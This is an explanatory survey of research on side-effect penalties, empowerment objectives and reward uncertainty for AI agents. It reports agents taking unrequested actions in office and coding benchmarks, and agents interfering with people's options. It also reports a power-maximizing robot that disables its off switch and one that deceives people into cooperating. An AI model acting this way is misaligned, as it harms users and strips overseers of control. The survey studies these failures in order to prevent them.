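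The state-change penalty did well in the static worlds because only the agent changes anything there, so a penalty on all change comes close to the hidden score. In the last task, new cells keep appearing, and the penalty fails as the starting-state baseline did in the gridworlds. Wainwright and Eckersley had already found that penalizing all change led their agents to destroy the sources of new cells in an otherwise empty region rather than let them work.

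Even in static worlds, the simple penalty costs reward, because moving a crate aside is as expensive as wedging it in a corner for good. For AUP, Turner and colleagues extend the limit on the penalty for one-step changes to longer ones. If an agent can get from one state to another and back, taking at most $k$ steps each way, then for any reward between 0 and 1 the attainable utilities of the two states differ by at most

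$$\frac{1-\gamma^{k}}{1-\gamma}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.97, a change that takes five steps to make or undo can alter an auxiliary value by at most 4.7, while an irreversible change can alter it by up to 33.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. In a separate set of runs on the easiest task, averaged over the last 100 episodes, AUP with the same default settings produced just over half of PPO's side effects, rather than 27.8 per cent. Turner and colleagues scored the agents on the levels they had trained on, usually eight at a time. Side effects tended to rise when agents trained on more levels, although even the worst AUP settings stayed below PPO. On the other hand, the researchers tuned their settings only on the easiest task and used them on all four, which is a fairer test than tuning on each.

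### How much the choice of goal mattered

A simpler auxiliary reward uses a random projection instead of the autoencoder. It shrinks the screen and takes a randomly weighted sum of the brightness of its points, which is closer to the random rewards of 2019. The projection had little effect on the static tasks, and on the clearing task it matched PPO on reward and side effects. When cells appeared at random, it removed 48 per cent of PPO's side effects, although the paper also lists it among the methods that did extremely poorly there. An arbitrary goal evidently did not give reliable protection, and much of the autoencoder version's protection seems to have come from the encoder's structure.

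The effect of the number of goals is harder to interpret. Four or eight auxiliary rewards did not beat one, which surprised Turner and colleagues because more rewards had helped in the gridworlds. They suggest that attainable utilities are correlated strongly enough here for a single reward to reflect the damage. But their test leaves open whether eight different goals would offer more protection than one. When the encoder outputs one number, every auxiliary reward is that number or a positive multiple of it, so eight rewards are one goal whose value eight networks estimate separately.

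Some of the benefit may also be unrelated to protecting goals. On the easiest task, AUP agents learned faster than PPO once the penalty began, and Turner and colleagues wonder whether the penalty was guiding them towards the task. That would be odd, since nobody designed the reward with the task in mind, but it could explain how the agents avoided side effects while earning as much reward or more.

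NeurIPS accepted the paper, and its reviewers mostly praised the result but cautioned against overstating it. One called it a proof of concept, and another noted that several of the main results overlap widely. A third doubted that realistic settings would offer a clear no-op or allow a long period of random exploration. The penalty restrains only the behaviour the agent finally learns, so it does not prevent damage during those first 1.1 million steps.

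Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, used the same worlds but no random goals. They trained a separate "safe" agent only to keep SafeLife's step-by-step measure of impact low, then penalised the working agent when its action probabilities moved away from the safe agent's. A safe agent from one task could guide working agents on other tasks without further training. However, somebody still has to supply the measure of impact, a requirement that random goals were meant to avoid.

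### Side effects in office work

Nobody has applied the SafeLife method unchanged to language models, partly because an agent with access to someone's inbox can't start by sending 100,000 random emails. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that work on the side effects of language-model agents has focused mostly on evaluation and much less on training.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of changes the user has authorised. A program replays what the agent did and counts any other change as collateral damage, apart from bookkeeping such as marking a message as read. In one task, the user asks for a reply to a client's complaint about a software failure. Four of the eleven models tested sent the reply and then added an unrequested comment to a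 linked support ticket.

Across 2,211 runs, the models met the user's goal 89.2 per cent of the time and caused collateral damage 15.2 per cent of the time. About half of the damaging runs had effects visible outside the organisation, such as an email to the wrong recipient.

Much of the collateral damage comes from 45 ambiguous tasks, such as forwarding "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when Alice has sent two with that subject. The models had instructions to ask in such cases, but acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of runs. On the other 156 tasks, the rate of collateral damage was 8.4 per cent, and 4.1 per cent of successful runs included some. The overall rate also depends on how strictly one defines authorisation. It falls from 15.2 to 7.6 per cent if only externally visible changes count. Three people judged 106 of the changes without seeing the program's verdicts. They reached a clear majority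 on 78 and agreed with the program on 72 of those.

The models differed far more in how often they caused collateral damage than in how often they met the goal. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 both met the goal about 88 per cent of the time, but DeepSeek caused collateral damage in 23.9 per cent of runs and GPT-5.4 in 7.5 per cent. Newer models have appeared since, so the individual rates will date quickly. On a riskier subset of tasks, telling three of the models to stop and confirm before making any external change, or changing anything the user hadn't named, cut damage by 52 to 71 per cent. It also lowered the share of goals met by 13 to 17 percentage points.

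SABench leaves out coding agents. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) tests them for "harmful success", in which an agent completes a harmless request but also deletes unrelated files, weakens access controls or corrupts data.

A penalty on attainable utility would probably catch the deleted files, since many goals need files. It is less likely to catch the email to the wrong customer, because an agent that sends one can still do nearly everything it could do before. The penalty would therefore be about the same for an unauthorised reply as for an authorised one. The two differ in whether the user wanted them sent, and random goals contain no information about that.

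### Replacing Q-values with scores

William Overman and Mohsen Bayati keep the form of the penalty but drop the Q-values. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in May 2026, a main model gives each possible action a score $U(s,a)$ for how useful it is. Several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules, give the same actions scores $q_i(s,a)$ of their own. One action serves as the cautious default $a_0$, for example deferring to a person. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

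$$U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|.$$

An overseer can therefore score any aspect of an action, and nobody has to work out what the agent could achieve afterwards. The penalty keeps AUP's absolute value, so it also penalizes actions that the overseers rate much better than the default.

The designer no longer chooses $\lambda$. Instead, the designer chooses a tolerable violation rate $\alpha$, and after each step the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and adjusts:

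$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\ell_t-\alpha).$$

Suppose the target $\alpha$ and the step size $\eta$ are both 0.1. A violation with a loss of 1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.09, and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. Nine clean steps cancel one violation, so $\lambda$ holds steady when one step in ten is a violation. If violations are more frequent, $\lambda$ keeps rising until the agent falls back on the default.

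Let $\bar\lambda$ be the strength at which the agent always chooses the default. Overman and Bayati prove that, provided $\lambda_0$ starts no higher than $\bar\lambda+\eta$, the average loss from step 0 to step $t$ is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}.$$

The proof works for any sequence of situations, including one that an adversary picks. It requires finitely many states and actions, a default that never causes a loss, and a loss that the system observes after every step. For every other action, at least one overseer must also give it a different score than the default, or no value of $\lambda$ could rule it out.

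The guarantee holds even if the overseers are poor judges. In that case $\lambda$ rises and the agent uses the default more often, which lowers reward but keeps the violation rate near its target. The guarantee depends on observing actual violations, so it covers only what the loss measures. It can also be weak for many steps. With $\bar\lambda$ at 1, $\lambda_0$ at 0 and $\eta$ at 0.1, the second term is still 0.11 after 100 steps.

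Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which players often gain by behaving badly. At each step, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about five possible actions for their value in the game. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same actions for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. Separate calls to Sonnet counted violations in 13 categories, such as stealing and betrayal. The loss was the number of violations beyond the fewest possible at that step, and the default was an action with the fewest violations. The results are averages over ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games.

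| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed within about three percentage points of their targets. The loosest target, 15 per cent, did not reduce reward in the first game but reduced it by about a fifth in the second.

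The test is less encouraging about protecting unknown preferences, the purpose random goals once served. The overseers' five subjects overlap heavily with the 13 categories, and the system used the violation counts to choose the default. The experiment shows that weaker models can help keep a stronger one from committing known violations, but it doesn't test whether the penalty protects anything missing from the list. Overman and Bayati add that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since one disaster in 10,000 steps would hardly change the average.

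### Naming the harms

If designers can name the harms, they can also penalise them directly during training. *RLVP* (Li and Shi, 2026) does this for agents that learn by acting. A program checks each action against fixed rules and subtracts reward for violations, such as deleting important files or making a phone call before completing a required check. It also adds a little reward for doing what a rule requires. The agent still earns its main reward for completing the task.

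On TerminalBench, where an agent types commands into a real computer system, training with the random-goal penalty reduced a small model's average violations per episode from 3.71 to 0.66. The model, Qwen3-4B, took about 13 productive actions per episode instead of about 4, so it hadn't become passive. But it completed only about 10 per cent of the tasks, roughly the same as without the penalties, so the result is weak evidence about how they would affect a model that can do the work.

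When Li and Shi removed the reward for completing the task and kept the penalties, success fell to zero in every run. They call this the inaction trap, and it resembles what happened to AUP agents when $\lambda$ was too high. They advise penalising specific bad actions and never a mere lack of progress, because an agent can most reliably avoid unproductive steps by doing nothing.

Direct penalties avoid most of the difficulties of AUP. They don't require Q-values for other goals, a no-op action, or random exploration to find an auxiliary reward. A rule against deleting a database applies even if the deletion has little or no effect on the agent's own abilities. But the agent receives no penalty for a harm that the rules don't cover. Li and Shi wrote their rules by hand from knowledge of each domain and describe finding such rules automatically as an open problem.

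## Protecting future tasks and other people's options

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) starts from a reason to care about side effects, rather than from a list of harms like Li and Shi's: people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. A robot that breaks a vase while crossing a room can't put flowers in it the next day. Krakovna and colleagues therefore reward the agent for remaining able to complete tasks that nobody has given it yet.

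### Rewarding an agent for what it could still do

Each possible future task pays 1 for reaching one particular state of the world. Its attainable utility is therefore that state's reachability, $V^*_i(s)=\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{N_i(s)}]$, where $N_i(s)$ is the number of steps that the best policy for task $i$ takes from state $s$. On top of its ordinary task reward, the agent receives

$$r_{\text{future}}(s)=\beta\,D(s)\sum_i F(i)\,V^*_i(s).$$

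$F(i)$ is the probability of task $i$, and Krakovna and colleagues make every state equally likely to be the goal. The designer chooses $\beta$, the weight of future tasks relative to the current one. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task ends and $1-\gamma$ before that, as if each step had a $1-\gamma$ chance of being the last. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent receives a hundredth of the future-task reward at each step before the end and the full reward at the end.

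Relative reachability improved on a simpler measure that rewards only the ability to return to the starting state. That measure is the same formula with a single future task.

### Why the agent takes away the sushi

This reward can lead the agent to interfere with other people. Suppose a dish of sushi is moving along a conveyor belt towards a person who will eat it. Once the person eats it, the agent can no longer complete any task that needs the sushi, so it has a reason to take the dish away.

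A simplified version of this example has two states, "uneaten" and "eaten". Each state has one future task, the two tasks are equally likely, and the discount factor is 0.9. While the sushi is uneaten, the agent could complete the "uneaten" task immediately and the "eaten" task in one step, for an average attainable utility of 0.95. After the person eats it, only the "eaten" task is possible, and the average falls to 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues show that the agent gains by keeping the sushi from the person unless the "eaten" task is at least $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as likely as the "uneaten" task, which is ten times in this example.

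They call this an interference incentive. The test for one is to set the ordinary task reward to zero and compare other policies with a baseline policy that represents what happens by default, such as always taking the no-op. If any other policy collects more future-task reward than the baseline, the agent has a reason to interfere.

To remove the incentive, they use the baseline policy to filter the tasks. The agent works out which state $s'$ the world would now be in if it had followed the baseline from the start. An imaginary reference agent sets off from $s'$ towards the same goal, and a future task pays only when both agents have arrived. The slower of the two therefore determines its value:

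$$V^*_i(s,s')=\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\,N_i(s'))}\big].$$

By default the person eats the sushi, so the reference agent can never reach the "uneaten" state and that task gives no reward. The average is now 0.5 if the agent leaves the dish alone and 0.45 if the agent takes it.

Krakovna and colleagues prove that the filter removes every interference incentive in a deterministic world, where each action has only one outcome. The filtered reward depends on the larger of two step counts, which is never below the reference agent's own count, so no policy can collect more than the baseline. In such worlds, the filtered reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability with an inaction baseline.

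The proof doesn't cover worlds with chance events. Suppose a person walking through a room has a 10 per cent chance of knocking over a vase, and the agent simulates the default outcome separately. If the agent does nothing, the vase survives in both the real and the simulated room with probability 0.81. If it blocks the person's way, that probability rises to 0.9, so the agent gains by blocking. The gain would disappear if the same accidents happened in both rooms, but Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to arrange this outside a simulation.

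Running the baseline from the start also gives the robot that left the front door open a reason to go back and close it. But it can again reward an agent for putting a rescued vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent for every state in which the vase is safe, instead of once for the rescue.

They compared the methods in small gridworlds, using a sample of ten future tasks to estimate the reward. In the two coin levels, the agent can collect coins faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. The table gives the average number of times per episode that the agent interfered with the sushi or caused a side effect. The methods in the last two rows use a neural network that estimates attainable utility for any state and goal.

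| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ability to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no filter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future tasks, filtered | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Network, no filter | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Network, filtered | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

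Only the filtered version avoided both problems. The network version is less reliable, but it was the only one that could run on the largest level, where it removed about two thirds of the side effects. Krakovna and colleagues chose the largest $\beta$ at which the agent still earned all of its task reward, or 90 per cent of it with the network. Unlike in their 2018 experiments, they didn't need to know the side effects to choose it, so a designer could do the same.

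### Counting what others can do

The future tasks are all tasks for the agent itself, so Filan's objection to AUP applies here too: the agent protects its own abilities, but people care about their own. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) has the agent consider how well others will be able to do after it finishes.

Their agent has a set of value functions, each of which gives the total reward that somebody else could expect from a given state, and a probability $P(V)$ for each. The functions may describe several agents or several possible goals of one agent, and the others may have different abilities from the agent's own. On finishing its task in state $s'$, the agent receives

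$$\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s'),$$

where $r_1$ is its ordinary reward. The numbers $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are "caring coefficients", which set how much the agent's own reward and other agents' prospects count. Without discounting, the unfiltered future-task reward is the special case in which every value function is the agent's own.

In their test world, two agents each have to make a box in a factory that has only one key. When both agents are active at once and the second follows a fixed routine, a selfish first agent leaves with the key. It scores −24, and the second agent, which can't finish its box, scores −123. Returning the key lowers the first agent's score by one point and raises the second's by 90, so with $\alpha_1$ at 1, the first agent returns it whenever $\alpha_2$ is above 1/90. When $\alpha_2$ exceeds 1, the first agent also lets the second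 use the key first. This shifts eight points from the first agent to the second and leaves the total at −58.

More care for others isn't always better. In a version where the agents work one after the other, a first agent with a high $\alpha_2$ carries extra materials to the factory, even though the second could fetch them at least as easily. In another example, an agent's shortest path to an exit crosses somebody's garden. The agent goes round if its coefficient for the gardener is 1, but if the coefficient is 10, it gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take the long way as well.

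Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also try replacing the average with the lowest value in the set and, separately, giving no credit for making anyone better off than they were at the start. In their example, several agents want to play with a doll. An agent using the average leaves the doll close to most of the others, and one using the lowest value leaves it where the farthest agent's walk is as short as possible. An agent that gets no credit for improvements leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make one of the others worse off.

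The method needs a realistic distribution over other agents' value functions, and the paper doesn't explain how to obtain one. The method also adds up rewards that different agents may measure on very different scales, so a person who reports losing 2,000 points over a trampled garden would count a hundred times as much as one who reports losing 20. An agent that expects a penalty for the state it leaves behind may also avoid finishing its task. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues rule this out only under certain conditions, for example when every step carries a penalty and there is no discounting.

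### Making human power the objective

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) drop the task reward. Their robot tries only to increase people's power, meaning their ability to reach a wide variety of goals, and it never forms a belief about which goals they have. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) derive a revised objective from a list of axioms.

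In the 2026 version, a goal is any set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The robot first estimates how well person $h$ could attain each goal $g$. This number, $C^g_h(s)$, is 1 if the world is already in one of the goal's states. Otherwise it is the probability that the person gets there, reduced by a factor $\gamma_h$ for each step of delay. The robot then combines all of the person's possible goals into one measure of power:

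$$I_h(s)=\log_2\sum_{g}C^g_h(s)^{\zeta}.$$

Somebody who can choose among eight goals and be sure of reaching the chosen one has three bits of power. Heitzig and Potham require the exponent $\zeta$ to be above 1, which favours reliable options, and they prefer 2. At that value, a choice between two certain outcomes is worth one bit, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, is worth zero because each outcome's probability of one half is squared to a quarter.

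### Trivial and vital goals

The formula gives every goal in the set the same weight. Suppose a person can choose any of 1,024 wallpaper patterns and can also visit a dying parent. If each counts as one goal, losing the visit reduces the person's power by about 0.001 bits. Krakovna and colleagues had made a similar objection to empowerment, the standard information-theoretic measure of an agent's control over its surroundings. Empowerment can stay the same when an agent makes one state unreachable and another reachable, so an agent could break a vase and offset the loss by making some other state reachable.

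The objective protects some vital things indirectly. A robot that values people's later power has a reason to keep them alive and healthy, because people who die can no longer make choices. But this doesn't help with the visit to the parent, which matters for its own sake and opens up few other possibilities.

Heitzig and Potham's axioms barely restrict the set of goals. Every state must belong to at least one goal, but a single goal containing every state would satisfy that. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the measure becomes distorted if the set divides some kinds of goal more finely than others, and they suggest making each state its own goal. The designer then no longer has to choose the goals, but the result depends on how finely the robot's model of the world distinguishes states. If the model records wallpaper in detail, the measure would still give extra weight to wallpaper.

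They also suggest weighting the goals by how likely people are to have them, and updating the weights as the robot learns. This would address the objection more directly, but it would give up some of the original advantage, because the robot would have to form beliefs about what people want.

### Predicting what people will do

To estimate whether a person could attain a goal, the robot needs a model of how somebody with that goal would behave. Heitzig and Potham suggest a mixture of habit and imperfect reasoning, in which a number $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person picks the best action. Allowing for mistakes makes the robot more considerate in some ways. If it can offer any number of options, each leading to a different goal, the best number is

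$$k=\frac{e^{\beta_h}-1}{\zeta-1}.$$

With $\beta_h$ at 3 and $\zeta$ at 2, this gives about 19 options. If there were more, the person would choose wrongly so often that their power would fall.

The robot also has a reason to ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99. If the robot obeys at once, the person's ability to get what they want is 0.89. Asking for one confirmation raises it to 0.96, but asking for a second lowers it slightly.

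If the model of behaviour is wrong, however, the robot may calculate that it is empowering people when it isn't. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", in which training produces convenient but inaccurate models, and they call for independent attempts to make the approach fail. Their robot also chooses higher-scoring actions more often, rather than always taking the highest-scoring one, because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power.

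Even an accurate model can give the robot a reason to deceive people. In one of Heitzig and Potham's examples, two people each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each reaches their goal with probability 3/4. If only one does, the cooperator succeeds with probability 1/3 and the other person always succeeds. If neither does, each succeeds with probability 1/6. A person who expects the other not to cooperate does better by cooperating, so the robot can get both to cooperate by making each believe, falsely, that the other won't. It prefers this to an outcome where both have accurate beliefs but one has only a 1/3 chance of success. Heitzig and Potham propose a penalty for differences between people's beliefs about each other's behaviour and their actual behaviour.

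Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, agree that an AI system should lean towards preserving people's options when it is unsure what they want. But they argue that it also has to model its effects on people's beliefs and preferences, because it can leave every external option open and still narrow what people believe or come to want.

### When one person's power reduces another's

An assistant that empowers its user may disempower other people. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, so the rest of the team can't find one.

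One way to measure a person's power is a form of empowerment, which is the amount of information their next few actions carry about the state the world ends up in. It is zero if the same thing happens whatever the person does. By this measure, an assistant disempowers a bystander if the bystander has less power over time than they would with a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. Reachability measures can miss this loss, because the bystander may still reach the same states through what others do, even though their own choices no longer make a difference.

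Yang and colleagues prove that an assistant disempowers a bystander if it favours actions that help the user and hurt the bystander, and the bystander's losses from those actions outweigh any gains elsewhere. This mostly restates what disempowerment means, so the experiments matter more. They generated gridworlds in which a user and a bystander walk to changing goals and an assistant moves boxes that may block their way. The bystander lost power in 27 to 96 per cent of these worlds, depending on the conditions. The rate varied greatly with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same, and more capable assistants did not always do more harm. Any loss of power counts as disempowerment under their definition, so these percentages measure how common it was, not how severe.

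Heitzig and Potham's answer is to include everyone in the objective and give the most weight to those with the least power:

$$P(s)=-\log_2\sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}.$$

Suppose two people have one bit each and $\xi$ is 1, as in the 2025 paper. The sum is then $\tfrac12+\tfrac12=1$. If the robot takes away one person's only bit, that person's term rises to 1, so the sum exceeds 1 and $P$ falls, however much the other person gains. Giving one person more choices therefore can't offset taking away the other's last one.

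This protection weakens as more people stand to gain. With three people the sum starts at 1.5, and the robot can bring it close to 1 by taking one person's last bit and making the other two very powerful. Heitzig and Potham prove that gains to $k$ other people, each starting with one bit, can never justify the loss if $k\le 2^{\xi}-1$. To protect one person against gains to a million others, $\xi$ would have to be about 20. At that value the formula is close to maximin over people, and the robot would ignore almost everyone except the least powerful.

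The formula doesn't always lead to equal shares. When the robot divides resources between two people, it splits the resources evenly if each person's power rises in proportion to their share, but it can score higher by giving everything to one person if power rises with the square of that share. The robot also has to know who counts as a person affected by its actions, which Heitzig and Potham acknowledge will be difficult on a large scale.

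### Power over time, and the off switch

Finally, the robot combines present and later power into a long-term total:

$$L(s_t)=-\log_2\mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{u\ge t}\gamma_r^{\,u-t}\,2^{-\eta P(s_u)}\Big)^{\rho}\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma_r$ sets how much weight the robot gives to later power. A larger $\eta$ makes the robot less willing to sacrifice power at one time for more at another, and a larger $\rho$ makes it more averse to uncertainty. The robot favours actions that lead to a higher $L$, and $\beta_r$ sets how strongly. When $\beta_r$ is 5, the robot is 32 times as likely to choose an action as an alternative worth one bit less.

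Heitzig and Potham tested the 2025 version in one gridworld, where a locked door separates a simulated person from their goal. The robot treated every open square as a possible goal and didn't know which one the person wanted. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. This shows that a robot can be useful without knowing what somebody wants, but the test was easy. The real goal was in the set, opening the door also made many other squares reachable, and no second person could lose out.

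One of their mathematical examples, about shutdown, is less reassuring. A robot with a pause button and a destroy button will usually disable the destroy button, because it expects people to have less power without its help. It usually leaves the pause button working, but this depends on how often it expects somebody to press it. In one calculation, where the robot's help raises a person's power from 90 to 100, the robot keeps the pause button working only if it expects the person to press it in fewer than about one in eleven steps.

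Heitzig and Potham reply that the robot resists only when doing so increases human power by its own measure, so it isn't clear that the behaviour is undesirable. But people need an off switch most when the measure or the robot's model is wrong, and then the robot's calculation isn't evidence that they are better off. Heitzig and Potham also make a more promising suggestion, which is to have the robot plan as if it had a small chance of breaking down or turning against human power. They propose this to keep people from depending on the robot too much, but it would probably also give the robot more reason to leave both buttons working.

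## Choosing cautiously among the rewards people might have meant

Heitzig and Potham's robot tries to be useful without forming any belief about what people want. An agent with some evidence about their preferences can instead narrow the possibilities to a set of plausible rewards and look for a plan that does acceptably on all of them. Whether a plan is acceptable depends on how the agent combines the plan's scores under the different rewards. Suppose a robot has three plans and three candidate rewards, and each reward has a probability of one third.

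| Plan | Reward A | Reward B | Reward C | Mean | Lowest score | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 10 | −8 | 4 | −8 | 10 |
| Detour | 6 | 4 | 1 | 3.67 | 1 | 6 |
| Do nothing | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

A plan's regret under a reward is how far its score falls below the best score any plan can get under that reward. The best scores under the three rewards are 10, 10 and 2, so the detour's regrets are 4, 6 and 1.

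A robot that maximises the mean takes the shortcut, as if it were certain that the average reward was the true one. A robot using maximin does nothing, because that guarantees a score of 2. It gives up the detour's higher scores under A and B to avoid losing one point under C. A robot using minimax regret takes the detour. If it can choose at random, it can lower its largest expected regret from 6 to 4 by taking the shortcut a third of the time and the detour otherwise.

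Maximin and minimax regret both ignore the probabilities, so they would make the same choices even if reward C had a one in a million chance of being right. Minimax regret can also depend on plans that the robot would never choose. For example, adding a fourth plan that scores −10, −10 and 12 raises the best possible score under C to 12. The largest regret then rises to 11 for the detour and 10 for doing nothing, so the robot switches from the detour to doing nothing.

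Conditional value at risk is a compromise between the mean and the lowest score. It is the average over the worst fraction of cases, and the designer chooses the fraction. Over the worst third, it equals the lowest score in this example. Over the worst two thirds, it is 1 for the shortcut, 2.5 for the detour and 2 for doing nothing, so the detour wins. A designer can also blend it with the mean:

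$$\lambda\cdot\text{mean}+(1-\lambda)\cdot\text{conditional value at risk},$$

where $\lambda$ is now the weight on the mean. Using the worst third, the robot does nothing if $\lambda$ is below 0.375, takes the shortcut if it is above about 0.96, and takes the detour in between.

### When the reward is only partly known

In *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*, Oh and Kim (2011) define a reward-uncertain Markov decision process, which they credit to earlier work by Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier. It replaces the usual single reward function with a set $\mathcal{R}$ of feasible rewards. Linear constraints describe the set, for example that a finished widget is worth between 2 and 5 points.

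Write $f(s,a)$ for the expected discounted number of times that a policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The policy's value is the sum of $r(s,a)f(s,a)$ over all states and actions, or $r\cdot f$ for short. The objective that Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, use is

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{r\in\mathcal{R}}\;\max_{g}\;\big(r\cdot g-r\cdot f\big).$$

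An imaginary opponent sees the agent's policy $f$, then picks a reward $r$ from the set and a rival policy $g$ to make $g$'s advantage over $f$ under $r$ as large as possible. If that advantage is $\delta$, no policy can beat the agent's by more than $\delta$, whichever reward in the set is true. The guarantee doesn't cover rewards outside the set.

The opponent has infinitely many rewards to choose from, so the program starts with a short list of the opponent's choices and finds the best policy against those. It then searches for the choice that gives this policy the largest regret, adds it to the list and solves the problem again. When the search finds nothing worse than what is already on the list, the policy is optimal. The search is slow, and because the exact problem is NP-hard, its running time can grow very quickly with the size of the problem. Regan and Boutilier also use a faster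 approximation, whose average error was well under 10 per cent in their tests. Oh and Kim speed up another method, which starts by listing every policy that is best for at least one feasible reward, since the opponent never needs any other policy.

### Which question to ask next

The agent can often shrink the set of rewards by asking someone. In the example, the robot only needs to know whether reward C is correct. If it is, the robot should do nothing. Otherwise, it should take the shortcut. Learning that A is wrong would tell the robot something about the person but leave the detour's largest regret at 6.

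If asking about C lowers the score by one point, the robot ends up with 9, 9 or 1, which is 6.33 on average and never more than one point short of the best plan. Asking is then the best choice by the mean and by minimax regret. A robot using maximin would not ask, because its lowest score would fall from 2 to 1.

Regan and Boutilier use regret to choose the questions. Each question is whether the reward for one action in one state is at least some number $b$. They set $b$ at the middle of the range that is still possible, so either answer halves the range. A simple strategy is to ask about the widest range. Theirs multiplies the width $\Delta(s,a)$ of each range by how often the agent's policy or the opponent's takes that action, and asks about the pair with the largest value of

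$$\Delta(s,a)\cdot\max\big(f(s,a),\,g(s,a)\big).$$

If neither policy ever takes an action, nobody has to answer a question about it.

They tested this on 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each. On average, they needed fewer than 50 questions to find a nearly optimal policy and fewer than 100 to find a provably optimal one. By then the ranges still had 67.8 per cent of their original total width. Always asking about the widest range reduced this to 15.6 per cent, but regret fell more slowly. In a larger problem, about dividing computing resources between two servers, regret was almost zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 per cent of the 900 unknown rewards. The same strategy with maximin policies led to questions about 68 per cent of them.

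An agent can therefore act well while knowing little about what people want, if it knows the preferences that its plans affect. The tests were favourable, though, because a program answered every question without error and the true reward always lay within the starting ranges.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) starts from a proxy reward and corrects it with human feedback. People judge behaviour from two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the current proxy. The paper's bounds on regret require, among other things, that both policies could still be optimal for the true reward given the feedback so far.

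The agent also needs a reason to let people decide. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study a robot that can act at once, do nothing or defer to a person who sometimes makes mistakes. They prove that the robot remains under the person's supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about what the person wants, rather than relying on a single best estimate. They also show that someone who has to choose between two things they can't compare may answer differently on different days, and that the robot will mistake this for irrationality. A set of questions should therefore let people say that they can't choose.

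### Treating the written reward as evidence

Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, derives its candidate rewards from one that a designer has already written. The designer chose that reward to produce good behaviour in a particular environment, so it is good evidence about what the designer wants there, but not about things that were absent from that environment.

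The method describes the robot's path by features $\phi$, such as the number of grass squares it crosses, and a reward by weights $w$ on those features, so a path scores $w\cdot\phi$. Let $\tilde w$ be the weights that the designer wrote, and $\tilde\phi$ the average features of the paths that a robot takes when it follows $\tilde w$ in the training world. The designer is more likely to have written $\tilde w$ if these paths score well under the true weights $w^*$:

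$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w^*\cdot\tilde\phi\big).$$

The number $\beta$ is larger for a more competent designer. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that some weights $w$ are the true ones:

$$P(w^*=w\mid\tilde w)\propto\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot\tilde\phi\big)}{Z(w)}\,P(w).$$

$P(w)$ is the probability of $w$ before seeing the written reward. $Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential for every reward the designer could have written. Without dividing by $Z(w)$, weights that give every path a high score would wrongly seem likely.

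Now suppose the training world contains no lava. Every path there crosses zero lava squares, so the weight on lava affects neither the exponential nor $Z(w)$. If that weight was initially independent of the others, its probability distribution doesn't change. So even if the designer gave lava a weight of zero, the robot learns nothing from this about whether lava is safe.

Calculating $Z(w)$ exactly would require planning for every reward the designer might have written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. One uses a random sample of those rewards. The other treats the written reward as $\beta$ demonstrations of good behaviour in the training world and infers the true reward from them in the usual way.

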